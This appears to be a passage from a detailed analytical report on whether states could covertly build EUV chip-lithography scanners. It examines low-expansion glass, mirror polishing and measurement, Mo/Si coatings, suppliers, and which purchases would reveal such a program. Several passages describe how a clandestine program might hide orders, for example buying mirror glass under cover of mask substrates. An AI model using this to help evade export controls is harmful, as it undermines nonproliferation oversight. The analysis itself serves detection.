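Hubei Feilihua, a quartz-glass company, has the clearest public record of any Chinese maker. In *Study on Key Manufacturing Process of Ultra-low Thermal Expansion Synthetic Quartz Glass* (2024), its engineers Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe how they made titania-doped glass from silicon tetrachloride and titanium tetrachloride vapour. They measured a CTE within 20 ppb/K of zero between 0 and 35 °C and could adjust the temperature at which it crosses zero. This resembles the third of SCHOTT's five classes, though over a narrower temperature range. They call their result the leading level in China but concede a gap with foreign manufacturers.

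China's market regulator, SAMR, issued a national standard for the material in 2025. *Titania doped silica glass for lithography* (2025) took effect that December and covers glass for the reflective optics of chip lithography, which in practice means EUV. Feilihua heads the list of drafters, which also includes the Changchun optics institute and several mask companies. The standard sets rules for production, inspection, delivery and acceptance, which an industry seldom writes unless it expects to trade the material. Meeting the standard is little evidence of quality, however, because its definition admits any titania-doped silica glass with an average CTE of up to 50 ppb/K over a stated temperature range, ten times the typical value that a normal scanner needs.

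Feilihua's *2026 Half-Year Report* (August 2026) claims breakthroughs in the weight and size of the company's titania-doped ingots. It says their expansion and optical homogeneity are close to the advanced international level but gives no numbers. It is much more specific about pure silica, reporting that ingots of over two tonnes are in stable production and on sale. The contrast suggests that the titania-doped glass is less mature, but it could also reflect secrecy. Feilihua withholds details of some of its quartz-fibre products as state secrets, though it does not give that reason for the titania-doped glass.

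Independent Chinese assessments are less optimistic than the company's. Zhang, Hai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the country's optical substrates lag significantly in purity, homogeneity and thermal stability. They also wrote that China still imported most large pieces of silica with few hydroxyl groups, a common impurity. This silica is a different product from low-expansion glass, but makers grow both from vapour and face some of the same problems. By August 2026 Feilihua was reporting that it had made large low-hydroxyl pieces, so the 2025 assessment may already be out of date.

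Measurement is another weak point. In *Review of principles, methods and system integration technology…*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe uniform CTE across a full-sized blank as a research priority. Traditional tests are accurate but require cutting a sample from the glass, so they cannot check every part of a blank intended for use. Wei and colleagues favour an ultrasonic method, which uses the speed of sound through the block to determine its local titania content, but they list precise sound-speed measurement and the effect of the glass's microstructure among the unsolved problems. China has a national standard for the sample-based approach, *Test method for linear thermal expansion of low-expansion glass* (2024), which uses laser interferometry.

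A clandestine program could partly avoid this problem by being selective, because it would need little glass. A blank of 3,000 cubic centimetres weighs under 7 kg. A fleet that needs a hundred projection mirrors and scraps half its blanks would use about 1.3 tonnes, less than one of Feilihua's big silica ingots. Blanks five times larger would still require less than seven tonnes. The glassmaker could run a poor process, map the CTE of each ingot and keep only the best regions, at a cost that no commercial customer would accept. Good CTE maps would matter more to such a program than a high factory yield. The glassmaker could also crush, mix and remelt uneven glass, a method that Kaller and colleagues propose for this purpose.

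### Russia's glass-ceramic

Russia can make low-expansion blanks in quantity. The Lytkarino optical glass plant near Moscow produces Sitall, the material used for the 91 segments of the Southern African Large Telescope's main mirror, each about a metre wide. Dealers commonly quote its CTE as within 150 ppb/K of zero, which is looser than SCHOTT's widest class. Selected pieces may be much better, but there is apparently no public evidence that any Sitall is as uniform as EUV-grade glass. Sitall is a glass-ceramic, so it would probably also need careful polishing, or an extra layer, to be smooth enough.

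By the scaling in the previous section, glass with a CTE of 150 ppb/K would suit a scanner running with about a thirtieth of the normal light, or three wafers an hour, which would be enough for research. A Russian production scanner would need better Sitall, imported blanks or a design that puts less heat into the mirrors.

### Cooled silicon and other substitutes

Silicon is the most interesting substitute because chipmakers already buy very pure, uniform crystals of it. At room temperature, it expands far too much for a full-power scanner. At about 124 K (−149 °C), however, its CTE passes through zero and it conducts heat around four times as well as at room temperature.

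Near the zero crossing, however, silicon's CTE changes by about 17 ppb/K for each degree, so the scanner would have to hold the mirror within 0.3 K of that temperature to keep the CTE below 5 ppb/K. Residual water vapour in the vacuum chamber would freeze onto the cold mirror and absorb EUV light. The mirror would also bend as it cooled, because the multilayer coating and the silicon shrink by different amounts, so opticians would have to measure its shape cold or predict the change to a fraction of a nanometre. No one appears to have built an EUV projection system this way. A program that tried would avoid the need for low-expansion glass, but solving these cooling problems would probably delay it by years.

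Uncooled silicon in a slow scanner is more realistic. Zhang, Hai and colleagues report that Tongji University in Shanghai has made flat silicon mirrors of 240 to 500 mm with a figure accuracy of 1.2 nm. That error is more than ten times the production allowance, and curved mirrors are harder to make, but the result shows that large silicon blanks are within reach of a Chinese university. The patent by Kaller and colleagues also mentions cordierite, a mineral whose expansion a maker can tune with additives. Anyone who lacked glass would need a new development project to use it.

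### The other customers

Astronomers are the best-known buyers. According to *Low-expansion glass for telescopes* (Woo, 2018), the Extremely Large Telescope in Chile will use nearly 800 Zerodur segments. SCHOTT also supplies lightweight mirrors for satellites. In August 2026, Ohara announced that a NASA-funded project had used Clearceram to demonstrate a way of making light, stable mirrors for space and defence (*CLEARCERAM®-Z Supports NASA SBIR*).

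Smaller pieces go to many other users. The distributor page *ZERODUR®*, from PGO, lists ring laser gyroscopes, optical flats and laser parts as uses. These gyroscopes sense rotation for navigation in aircraft and missiles, so some governments have a reason unrelated to chips to make the glass themselves. Edmund Optics offers polished Zerodur mirror substrates as catalogue items through its Shenzhen branch, at the loosest of SCHOTT's tolerances.

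EUV masks provide the best cover for an order of mirror glass. Toppan's *EUV Masks* explains that masks need low-expansion substrates because they heat up as they absorb light. The mirror and mask trades use the same Corning grade. An observatory's order would look odd if it specified a thick blank with a thermal expansion coefficient that crosses zero near 30 °C, tight uniformity and few striae. A mask company could plausibly order the same block to slice into substrates. A clandestine program would need masks too, so it could order the glass for both together.

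### Who would have to import

China would probably not have to import glass for a first scanner. Feilihua's published thermal expansion figure of 20 ppb/K already meets the limit on average expansion for a scanner running at a tenth of normal light, and the program could select the most uniform pieces. Striae remain a risk because they can leave ripples on the mirror surface, which running the scanner slowly would not reduce.

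It is less certain that China could make the glass for a fleet of full-power scanners. As of late 2026, no public measurement shows Chinese glass with the uniformity that ZEISS wants, and a program in a hurry would have good reason to prefer blanks from Corning or SCHOTT. But the remaining obstacle is making a few tonnes of glass uniform enough, and a company with Feilihua's equipment and national backing could plausibly do that within a few years. Detecting an import would therefore be informative, but an absence of imports would be very weak evidence that China was not building scanners.

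Russia could also use its own glass-ceramic for the mirrors of a slow research scanner. It seems more dependent than China on imports for production optics, because it has shown that it can make the material in volume but has not shown that it can reach EUV quality.

The United States, Germany and Japan have makers of low-expansion glass, so a program in any of them could buy it domestically. Most other countries have no known producer of large low-expansion blanks. A program there would have to import the glass, persuade a Chinese or Russian maker to sell it, or use silicon or fused silica instead and accept low output.

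## Evidence on polishing and measuring mirrors to sub-nanometre accuracy

After obtaining the glass, a program still has to shape it into mirrors. Each projection mirror in a production scanner may deviate from its design by only about 0.09 nm rms. No machine can polish that accurately in a single run, so makers repeatedly measure and polish each mirror, and the measuring is harder than the polishing.

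### How the loop works

A machine can remove glass but not add it, so the software sets a target surface just below the lowest point of the height map. It then calculates the dwell times that would reach this target. The depth removed at a point x is the sum of what the tool takes from all the positions on its path:

removal(x) = Σ f(x − xᵢ) × tᵢ

Here f is the tool's footprint, the depth it removes per second at a given distance from its centre, and tᵢ, which cannot be negative, is the time the tool spends at position xᵢ.

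A tool cannot correct details much finer than its footprint. If an ion beam has a bell-shaped profile 10 mm wide at half its height, and its dwell time rises and falls every 20 mm, it cuts a ripple 41% as strong as an infinitely narrow beam would. At a period of 10 mm, the ripple is just under 3% as strong. To cancel a ripple with a 10 mm period and an amplitude of 1 nm, the beam would have to remove an average of about 35 nm from the surface, and small mistakes in the dwell times would leave new errors.

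Repeated polishing and measuring can reduce coarser errors quickly. If each pass removes 70% of the remaining error, four passes reduce a 10 nm error to about 0.08 nm. Real mirrors need more passes, because each pass also adds some roughness, and progress stops once the remaining error is as small as the measurement uncertainty.

### Finishing methods

Makers combine several tools because each works best on a different scale of error. ZEISS polishes its mirrors and then corrects them by ion-beam figuring (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021, *High NA EUV optics*). It has also used magnetorheological finishing, which *Optics for EUV Lithography* (Lowisch, Kuerz and colleagues, 2007) describes as the fast tool in the set.

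In computer-controlled polishing, a machine moves a small pad and an abrasive slurry over the glass. This typically corrects errors a centimetre or more across and reduces the shape error from micrometres to a few nanometres. The pad can make the glass very smooth at the finest scale, but its path may leave ripples a few millimetres apart, which cause flare.

Magnetorheological finishing replaces the pad with a ribbon of fluid containing iron particles and abrasive. A magnet stiffens the fluid at the point of contact with the glass. The fluid does not wear out as a pad does, so its footprint stays stable and the amount of glass it removes is easy to predict. The ribbon tends to leave shallow grooves, often several tenths of a nanometre deep, so another tool has to smooth the mirror afterwards.

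In ion-beam figuring, a beam of ions, usually argon, knocks atoms off the mirror's surface in a vacuum. Nothing presses on the mirror, so the beam works as well at the edge as in the middle. This makes it the best method for reducing errors in the mirror's overall shape from a few nanometres to below 0.1 nm. It does little to smooth the surface, and it can roughen a glass-ceramic such as Zerodur because it removes the crystals and the glass around them at different rates.

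The gentlest method is elastic emission machining, in which flowing water carries fine particles past the mirror. The particles bond chemically to atoms that stick out from the surface and pull them off. The method can leave a surface smooth to the atomic level but removes material very slowly. A Chinese review, *Research progress of elastic emission machining in optical manufacturing* (2021), presents it as a response to the needs of EUV optics, whose errors must stay below a nanometre, or even a few dozen picometres, at every scale.

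Smoother mirrors reduce flare, the stray light scattered by surface roughness. Murakami's *Development of Full-Field Extreme Ultraviolet Exposure Tools* (2012) describes the mirrors that Nikon made for EUV1, its experimental scanner. Their mid- and high-frequency roughness was about 0.1 nm, and the projection optics had 8.5% flare. Nikon later halved the roughness on new mirrors and estimated that flare would fall to 2.6%. Scattered light varies with the square of roughness, so halving the roughness should reduce flare to about 2.1%, reasonably close to Nikon's estimate.

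### Measuring the shape

Makers usually measure the mirrors with a Fizeau interferometer. A laser beam passes through a reference lens, whose last surface reflects a little of the light. The rest goes on to the mirror and returns, and the two reflections form bright and dark fringes that show where the mirror departs from the reference. Projection mirrors are aspheres, curved surfaces that do not form part of a sphere, so an ordinary spherical beam does not match their shape. The maker adds a null optic, a lens or hologram that bends the beam so that every ray would hit a perfectly shaped mirror head-on. Laser Focus World's *High-NA EUV optics are on their way* describes a hologram test of this kind that Zygo, an American maker of interferometers and precision optics, used for MET5, a two-mirror research system with an NA of 0.5.

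Small temperature differences in the air can distort the measurement even when the air is still. Air's refractive index changes by about one part per million per kelvin, so in a 10 cm gap between lens and mirror, a difference of a thousandth of a kelvin looks like a 0.1 nm bump. Nikon's older interferometer had a long gap because the null lens sat between the reference surface and the mirror. According to Murakami, Nikon moved the reference surface to the other side of the null lens and gave it the same aspheric shape as the mirror, so that the two could sit close together. Repeated measurements then agreed to 2 picometres (pm, thousandths of a nanometre) rms, or 6 pm if the mirror was taken out and put back between measurements.

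*The First 0.5 NA Projection Optic for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (Cummings, Ashworth and colleagues, 2013) reports that Zygo's tests of one MET5 mirror agreed to 16 pm. Tests of the other agreed only to about 60 pm, mainly because they needed a larger gap, though Zygo later cut the difference to 17 pm. ZEISS measures the much bigger mirrors of its high-NA machines in a vacuum. ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024) describes vacuum chambers 5 metres across and a 150-tonne measuring machine, which ZEISS and ASML developed together because nobody made such a machine.

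Gravity bends a mirror by far more than the permitted error. A flat disc of low-expansion glass, 300 mm wide and 50 mm thick, sags by about 50 nm in the middle if it rests on its rim, and turning it over reverses the sag. Some of a scanner's mirrors face up and others face down, so Nikon built separate interferometers for the two groups to measure each mirror in the orientation it would have in the scanner. Clamps also distort the glass, so Nikon had to design a new holder that put as little force on it as possible.

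Nikon measured roughness with a commercial interference microscope for errors between a micrometre and a millimetre across, and with an atomic force microscope for finer ones. ZEISS checks its high-NA mirrors with a small interferometer that measures a patch about 5 mm wide.

### Why repeatability is not accuracy

An interferometer compares a mirror with a reference, so any error in the reference ends up in the mirror. If Nikon's reference surface were off by 0.2 nm, the instrument would reproduce that error to within 2 pm, and the polishing machine would copy it into every mirror. The best-known case is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose main mirror was polished very precisely to the wrong shape because part of the null optic was 1.3 mm out of place.

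Repeatability is the agreement between measurements when nothing has changed. Reproducibility also includes the effect of removing and remounting the mirror. ZEISS put repeatability at 12 pm and reproducibility at 20 pm in 2007, and Migura (2018), in *Optics for EUV Lithography*, gives about 10 and 20 pm. Neither figure measures how close the result is to the true value. Averaging nine measurements with independent random errors of 60 pm reduces the random error to 20 pm, but it does not reduce an error in the reference, which is the same in every measurement.

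A maker can find such an error only by comparing independent methods. The point-diffraction interferometer is useful here because it needs no polished reference surface. Its reference is the nearly perfect spherical wave that forms when light passes through a tiny hole. *Ultra-high accuracy optical testing* (Goldberg, Naulleau and colleagues, 2005) describes two versions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used visible light to test single mirrors and assembled systems. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested complete systems with EUV light from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense light. For the sharpest optics, the Berkeley group cut holes 25 to 35 nm wide in thin nickel.

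The two laboratories measured the same nine optical systems, carrying them back and forth between the sites. After years of refinement, their best agreement was about 0.25 nm rms, whereas different EUV methods agreed to about 0.1 nm. An earlier paper from the Berkeley group, *Honing the accuracy of extreme ultraviolet optical system testing* (Goldberg, Naulleau and colleagues, 2001), put the EUV instrument's accuracy at better than 0.05 nm for optics with an NA of 0.1, and its repeatability at several times better than that. At least one of the two laboratories' instruments therefore had an error much larger than the scatter in its own measurements. The largest disagreements were in the broadest distortions, such as astigmatism, which technicians also try to remove during alignment.

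Another advantage of testing with EUV light is that only an EUV test shows the coating's full effect on the wave, because EUV light reflects from within the coating and visible light does not. Nikon used ordinary light in the factory and calibrated that instrument against an EUV interferometer that it built with Canon at a Japanese synchrotron. It also developed an interferometer inside the EUV1 scanner. Nikon's *The Future of 450 mm and EUV Highlighted at LithoVision* says this could set the wavefront to within 0.03 nm rms of a target, which again describes control more than accuracy. ZEISS tests its finished systems with EUV light in its own plant. China has several synchrotrons, and a clandestine program with access to one could do this work without importing a light source.

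Chinese researchers have also been working on the calibration of null optics. AlphaGalileo's *Accuracy verification methodology for CGH used for testing ultra-large aperture mirrors* describes how a group at the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics checks the hologram for a large telescope mirror with a smaller optical element that should produce an equivalent result. It calls the calibration of such holograms a long-standing difficulty. *Research progress of full-spatial frequency error measurement and defect detection technology*, a 2025 review by Li, Kuang and colleagues, led from Zhejiang University, surveys ways of measuring EUV mirrors at every scale of error. These publications show that Chinese researchers understand the problem, but neither reports a finished set of mirrors.

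### Published results

The table lists the main public results, all in nanometres rms. The American figure comes from *Performance upgrades in the EUV Engineering Test Stand* (Tichenor, Replogle and colleagues, 2002), and the MET5 figures come from *Development of a high numerical aperture EUV lithography tool* (Naulleau, Allezy and colleagues). The last row comes from *EUV Imaging Mirrors* (2026), a data sheet from the French electronics company Thales. A dash means there is no comparable value.

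| Optics | Mirrors and NA | Figure error | Mid-frequency roughness | High-frequency roughness | System wavefront error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Engineering Test Stand, second set (2002) | 4, NA 0.10 | – | – | – | 1.20 | Tichenor and colleagues |
| ZEISS, single mirror (2007) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.07 | – | Lowisch and colleagues |
| Nikon, EUV1 (2012) | 6, NA 0.25 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | 0.4 | Murakami |
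| ZEISS, first customer optics (2012) | 6, NA 0.33 | 0.09 | – | – | under 0.4 | Lowisch and colleagues, 2012 |
| Zygo, MET5 (mid-2010s) | 2, NA 0.5 | 0.04 and 0.08 | 0.12 and 0.14 | 0.08 and 0.09 | 0.21 at field centre | Naulleau and colleagues |
| Changchun Institute, research optics (2017) | 2 | – | – | – | under 0.75 | the institute's announcement |
| ZEISS, high-NA mirrors in production (2021) | NA 0.55 | under 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.06 | – | – | Wischmeier and colleagues |
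| Thales, near-spherical silica mirrors (2026) | sold singly or in sets | under 0.5 | under 0.3 | under 0.1 | – | Thales |

These numbers are only roughly comparable because makers include different ranges of detail. The American optics had a wavefront error of 1.20 nm when the map included fine ripples, but Goldberg and colleagues (2005) give 0.69 nm for the best optics of the same design, counting only broad distortions. ZEISS's 2007 mirror had a mid-frequency roughness of 0.13 nm over the full range of scales that causes flare and 0.06 nm over a narrower range. A claim of "0.1 nm" from an unknown laboratory means little unless the laboratory specifies the range.

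The high-NA row describes production that ZEISS was still building up in 2021. Wischmeier and colleagues give about 0.02 nm as an example of the accuracy it needed.

The Changchun Institute's best public result is nine years old. In 2017 it announced a two-mirror system with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm, which had printed 32 nm lines. The American Micro-Exposure Tool had reached 0.55 nm in 2004. If all of Changchun's 0.75 nm came from independent errors on the two mirrors, each mirror would have been off by about 0.27 nm, three times the allowance for a production scanner. Six such mirrors would give a wavefront error of 1.3 nm, which fails even the Maréchal criterion. The 2017 system was good enough for research, and the institute has had plenty of time to improve since.

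China's National University of Defense Technology, in Changsha, has built its own magnetorheological and ion-beam finishing machines. Its published results appear to cover only single mirrors and test pieces. They are evidence that China has the tools, but not that anyone has used them to make an EUV projection system.

Russia's Institute for Physics of Microstructures has gone through the whole process on a small scale. Egorov, Zorina and colleagues (2020) describe a lithography objective with two aspheric mirrors for light of 13.4 nm. They used an ion beam several times to correct local errors, and measured the aberrations of the assembled objective. The institute has developed its own point-diffraction interferometers. This is good evidence that Russia can make optics for a research tool, but those for a six-mirror scanner would be much harder to make.

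### From one good mirror to an aligned set

Good mirrors must also be aligned well to make a good optical system. Each mirror can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so a four-mirror system has 24 adjustments and a six-mirror system has 36. Many of these adjustments have similar effects on the image, so it is hard to tell which mirror is out of place.

The team behind the Engineering Test Stand first measured the coated mirrors and recalculated the best spacing for their actual shapes, so that some of the errors would cancel. It placed the mirrors to within about 10 micrometres using a coordinate measuring machine, which locates points on an object by touch. Then it measured the wavefront at many points in the image and corrected it with only eight of the 24 adjustments. During final alignment, the team found astigmatism that grew across the image, which the motors could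 not remove. Tichenor and colleagues did not yet know the cause and postponed the repair, which would require returning to the mechanical stage of alignment.

Zygo did better a decade later. Two mirrors with figure errors of 0.04 and 0.08 nm should together produce a wavefront error of

2 × √(0.04² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.18 nm

The finished system had a wavefront error of 0.21 nm at the centre of its field, so mounting, coating and alignment had added very little. *Fabrication of EUVL micro-field exposure tools with 0.5 NA* (Girard, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) reports that this required mounts that barely deformed the glass and control of the mirrors' positions to a few tens of nanometres. The error rose to as much as 0.43 nm away from the centre of a field only a fraction of a millimetre long, whereas a scanner has to keep its wavefront error low along a 26 mm strip.

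The group that built HiNA, an earlier Japanese research tool, made better mirrors with each attempt. The first pair had a wavefront error of 7.5 nm, the second 1.9 nm and the third 0.9 nm. Based on the shapes of its mirrors, the third pair should have had an error of about 0.7 nm, and the rest appeared during assembly. A new program should expect to discard at least one complete set of optics, including the blanks.

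Mirrors that fitted together perfectly when bare may no longer do so once coated. Stress in the coatings bends the mirrors, differs from one coating run to the next, and relaxes over the following months. For MET5, Cummings and colleagues calculated that this relaxation would add no more than 0.04 nm at the centre of the field. *Wavefront aberrations induced by coatings in high-precision imaging systems*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, simulates a six-mirror system with an NA of 0.25 and finds that even a uniform coating raises the wavefront error from 0.22 to 11 nm. Most of that is tilt, which shifts or rescales the image and which a designer can allow for in advance. Wang's group, at the Changchun Institute, is therefore at least modelling a full production-style system.

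The Beijing Institute of Technology has studied alignment too. In *Compensator Selection and Accuracy Analysis for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithographic Objective* (2015), Cao, Li and Sun simulated the assembly of a 0.33 NA system with ordinary errors of 2 or 3 micrometres in the tightest positions and 5 microradians in tilt. After six fine adjustments accurate to 0.1 micrometres, about 98% of the simulated systems came out below 1 nm. In *Optical design of hybrid surface EUV lithography objective* (2025), Yu, Nan and colleagues bring this down to 0.5 nm with a design that they say is also much easier to make and test. That is close to the 0.4 nm measured for Nikon's EUV1, but it is a calculated figure.

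No public Chinese paper up to October 2026 appears to report the measured wavefront of a six-mirror EUV system. This is only mild evidence that no working set of mirrors exists, because a secret program that had one would have strong reason not to publish the measurement.

### From one set to series production

ZEISS had one mirror with a figure error of 0.04 nm in 2007, but it did not report the first customer optics for a 0.33 NA scanner until 2012. Part of the delay is explained by the later mirrors being larger and steeper. A factory also has to meet the tolerance on every mirror in every set, while a laboratory can publish just its best one.

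ZEISS had delivered more than 140 optical systems with an NA of 0.33 by June 2021, according to Wischmeier and colleagues, and more than 180 a year later. That is about 40 systems a year, or 240 projection mirrors, which works out to nearly five mirrors a week. Demand has since exceeded ZEISS's production capacity, and Li's *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* reported in July 2026 that the company was expanding production in Germany to relieve a critical constraint on ASML's output.

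New capacity takes years to build even for the most experienced maker. The buildings for high-NA optics were under construction in October 2017, and ZEISS announced the first delivery of a high-NA machine in January 2024. ZEISS estimates that research and development for that generation took about ten million working hours, or close to 6,000 person-years, and counts some 1,200 partners in the wider network. A clandestine program could copy the older 0.33 NA generation with much less effort, because it would know that the approach works and could read the patents, but it would still need many skilled people.

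Nikon mastered the optics but never sold a production EUV scanner. The wavefront error of its EUV1 tool was 0.4 nm, about the same as that of ZEISS's first 0.33 NA optics, although EUV1's lower NA made its mirrors easier to make. Nikon also had plans for an NA of 0.4 or more. Any search for outside help should therefore include Nikon and Zygo, and perhaps Thales, as well as ZEISS. Thales is the furthest from production quality. Its catalogue limit for figure error is more than five times the production allowance, and it is still working to keep the wavefront error of its assemblies at around a nanometre during operation. Its silica mirrors would suit microscopes and small research tools.

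As a rough estimate, suppose each mirror goes through 20 rounds of correction and each round occupies an interferometer for a day, including the time for temperatures to settle. The six projection mirrors for one scanner would take 120 days on one instrument. A fleet of 18 scanners built over five years needs about 22 good mirrors a year, or 440 days of measurement, not counting rejects. Two interferometers would barely be enough, and in practice the program would want more, because each of the six mirror designs needs its own null optic and some mirrors have to be measured facing down.

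### Who sells the machines

Ordinary companies sell most of the finishing equipment. QED Technologies in the United States is the leading supplier of magnetorheological machines, and Zeeko in Britain makes computer-controlled polishers. In Germany, scia Systems and NTG build ion-beam machines. JTEC in Japan uses elastic emission machining to make mirrors for X-ray laboratories, and its customers normally buy the finished mirrors instead of the machine.

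Zygo and 4D Technology, both American, are among the main makers of precision interferometers. Bruker in the United States and Park Systems in South Korea sell atomic force microscopes. A good commercial interferometer comes with a stable laser, a camera and tested software, but it is not accurate enough for EUV mirrors. Catalogue reference lenses are typically accurate to about a twentieth of a wavelength of red light, or 30 nm from the highest point to the lowest, so the buyer would have to make and calibrate much better ones.

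Most buyers of this equipment have no interest in lithography, so the required accuracy is sometimes a better clue than the machine. Goldberg and colleagues (2005) compare the Micro-Exposure Tool with a solar telescope that also works in EUV light. The telescope's mirrors were allowed a roughness of up to 0.44 nm, and the lithography mirrors only 0.1 to 0.2 nm. A buyer who claims to make telescopes but asks for 0.1 nm at every scale ought to explain why. ZEISS also makes mirrors for synchrotrons, which could have a good reason to need very smooth ones.

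### What a program would still have to buy

China probably does not need to import a complete finishing machine to make one set of projection mirrors. It has domestic magnetorheological and ion-beam machines, and in early 2026 a Chinese team reported a new focused ion source that it says runs stably for long periods. China also has synchrotrons for testing with EUV light and institutes that can design null optics. The Changchun result of 2017 shows that Chinese researchers combined these skills at least once, though not to production accuracy.

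A production program would have more reason to buy abroad. Buying several matched ion-beam machines and interferometers from experienced suppliers would save time, and foreign machines may hold their settings better over hundreds of mirrors. But the program might already own such machines, and lacking one would only slow it down. That delay could make an export refusal useful even if the original order revealed nothing.

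Null optics would be much more revealing. A hologram or reference lens has to match one particular mirror, so its drawing shows the mirror's shape almost as clearly as the mirror's own drawing. A program aware of this would make the part domestically. A shop that writes chip masks with an electron beam has much of the equipment for making a hologram, but proving that the result is accurate to 0.1 nm is harder. A newcomer would probably want help with that calibration more than with any other step in polishing and measuring. The help could be a hired specialist or time on someone else's instrument, and neither would appear in customs data as a shipment of optics.

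Russia could probably make the mirrors for a research tool with its own ion-beam and measuring equipment, but it has shown nothing close to the capacity needed for a fleet of machines. The United States, Germany and Japan could supply a program from domestic firms. Most other countries would have to import the finishing machines and interferometers and spend years learning to use them. An order for a whole polishing and measuring line from a country with no established optics industry would therefore be worth investigating.

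## Evidence on molybdenum-silicon coatings: who can deposit them

Even a well-polished mirror reflects almost no EUV light without a molybdenum-silicon coating. Many physics laboratories can deposit this coating on a small flat sample, but it is much harder to coat a large curved mirror evenly enough to preserve the accuracy of its polished surface.

### How the layers go on

Magnetron sputtering is the most common way to deposit molybdenum-silicon coatings. The operator pumps out a chamber and lets in argon at about a millionth of atmospheric pressure. A voltage turns the argon into a plasma and drives its ions into a slab of molybdenum or silicon, called the target, where they knock atoms loose. Magnets behind the target hold electrons near its surface, which keeps the plasma dense. The loose atoms stick to the mirror, which spins as it passes from one target to the other.

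If power and pressure stay constant, the thickness of each layer depends only on deposition time. *Design and fabrication of robust broadband extreme ultraviolet multilayers* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple machine in Changchun that deposited silicon at 0.32 nm a second and molybdenum at 0.19 nm a second. Its timer worked in whole seconds, so each layer could easily be a tenth of a nanometre too thick or too thin. Better machines control the speed at which the mirror moves past the target.

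In ion-beam sputtering, a separate gun fires ions at the target, so the mirror sits outside the plasma and at a lower pressure. The method is slow, but makers of EUV mask blanks favour it because it leaves smooth, dense layers and sheds few particles. Electron-beam evaporation melts the material and lets its vapour condense on the mirror. The atoms arrive with too little energy to settle into a smooth film, so an ion gun must smooth the layers as they grow. FOM, the Dutch institute that coated some of ZEISS's mirrors for ASML's first trial scanner, specialised in this combination.

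Purchases of the raw materials would not reveal a secret lithography machine, because the coating on a mirror 300 mm wide contains less than a tenth of a gram of molybdenum, and even a wasteful machine can coat many mirrors from one target.

### What lowers the reflectivity

Molybdenum and silicon react where they touch and form a thin mixed layer. By combining X-ray and EUV measurements of a mask blank, Makhotkin and colleagues found that the boundary is broader where molybdenum lies on silicon than where silicon lies on molybdenum. Roughness blurs the boundaries too. If the blur has a width σ, each boundary reflects a smaller amplitude, by the factor

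exp[−½ × (4πσ/λ)²]

With this factor, the reflectivity formula from the section on optical theory gives 72% for 40 pairs with perfect boundaries, 69% for a blur of 0.5 nm, 66% for 0.7 nm and 58% for 1 nm.

The usual remedy is a barrier layer, a few tenths of a nanometre of a third material between the molybdenum and silicon. A group at Lawrence Livermore reached 70% reflectivity in 2002 with boron carbide barriers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai tried carbon in *Thickness Control and Thermal Stability of Large‐Diameter Mo/Si Multilayer Films* (2024). Their plain coating reflected 64.4%, and a version with carbon at one of the two boundaries reflected 66.4%. After two hours at 300 °C, the plain coating reflected 55.4% and its peak had moved by 0.51 nm, about the full width of the band it reflects, which would have made it almost useless alongside normal mirrors.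 A coating with carbon at both boundaries lost only 1.8% and its peak moved by 0.02 nm.

Faster deposition can also cause mixing. Penkov, Kopylets and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis and structural analysis of Mo/B periodical multilayer X-ray mirrors*, coated silicon wafers with up to 300 pairs of molybdenum and boron layers to reflect 6.7 nm light. When they raised the power on the boron target from 280 to 330 watts to save time, the wafer's final temperature rose from 78 to 120 °C and the mixed layers thickened. They calculated that perfect layers would reflect 60% of the light, and that the measured roughness and mixing would reduce this to 49%. The team came from universities in China, Ukraine and South Korea and used a custom-built Korean chamber, which suggests how widely the basic skill has spread.

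Errors in layer thickness are most harmful to broadband coatings, which use deliberately unequal layers to reflect light over a wide range of angles. Kuang and colleagues designed one to reflect a constant 52% from 0 to 16°. Its reflectivity, measured at the Hefei synchrotron, varied between 45% and 55%, a difference they could explain by random errors in the layers. Ordinary coatings tolerate such errors better because the errors partly cancel over 40 equal pairs of layers.

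A finished coating also needs protection. Inside a scanner, EUV light breaks up traces of water and oil vapour, which leaves oxide and carbon on the mirrors. A capping layer slows this. The mask blank that Makhotkin and colleagues measured had a 3 nm ruthenium cap. Huang, Zeng and colleagues at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics are working on the same problem. Their paper, *Research Progress on Surface Contamination and Cleaning Techniques*, reviews ways to prevent and remove tin, carbon and oxide.

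Mediocre coatings would only slow a scanner down. With ten mirrors that reflect 65% each instead of 70%, it would expose about half as many wafers.

### From a flat sample to a curved mirror

A flat sample needs a uniform coating. On a curved mirror, light arrives at different angles in different places, so by the Bragg condition the layers must be thicker where it arrives more obliquely. Sputtering tends to do the opposite. When a Tongji group coated a 200 mm curved substrate, the layer pairs were 7.09 nm thick at the centre and 7.00 nm at the edge, although the design called for the thickness to increase towards the edge. *Comparative Study on Microstructure of Mo/Si Multilayers Deposited on Large Curved Mirror* (2023) reports that the group then used a shadow mask, a metal plate that blocks some of the atoms on their way to the mirror, and kept the thickness of the pairs within 0.02 nm,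 or 0.3%, of the design.

Tongji's coating is uniform enough to reflect light well, but not to preserve the shape of a projection mirror. It had 50 pairs of layers, so an error of 0.02 nm in each pair adds up to 1 nm at the surface. A production mirror may deviate from its intended shape by only about 0.09 nm rms in total. Even if the coating used up that whole allowance, its thickness would have to be uniform to within about 0.03%, ten times better than Tongji's result, though alignment loosens this requirement somewhat.

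American laboratories met a similar requirement two decades ago. McCarthy writes in *Multilayer Coating Shows Atomic Precision* that the thickest and thinnest parts of a coating for the government and industry prototype could differ by no more than one layer of atoms. Livermore later coated the two mirrors of the Micro-Exposure Tool by varying their speed past the target. Soufli and colleagues reported in 2007 that these coatings added less than 0.1 nm rms of figure error.

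The Changchun Institute claims about the same. *Measurement of Thickness Uniformity of Optic Multilayer Based on Surface Figure Measurement* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) mapped a mirror's shape with an interferometer before and after coating and used a computer model to account for the bending. It found the coating uniform to better than 0.1 nm rms, and a reflectometer gave broadly the same profile. The Tongji comparison also cites a group that appears to be Changchun's for an error below 0.09% on a curved mirror 184 mm across. On a coating 280 nm thick, that is at most 0.25 nm, which is consistent with the institute's own claim.

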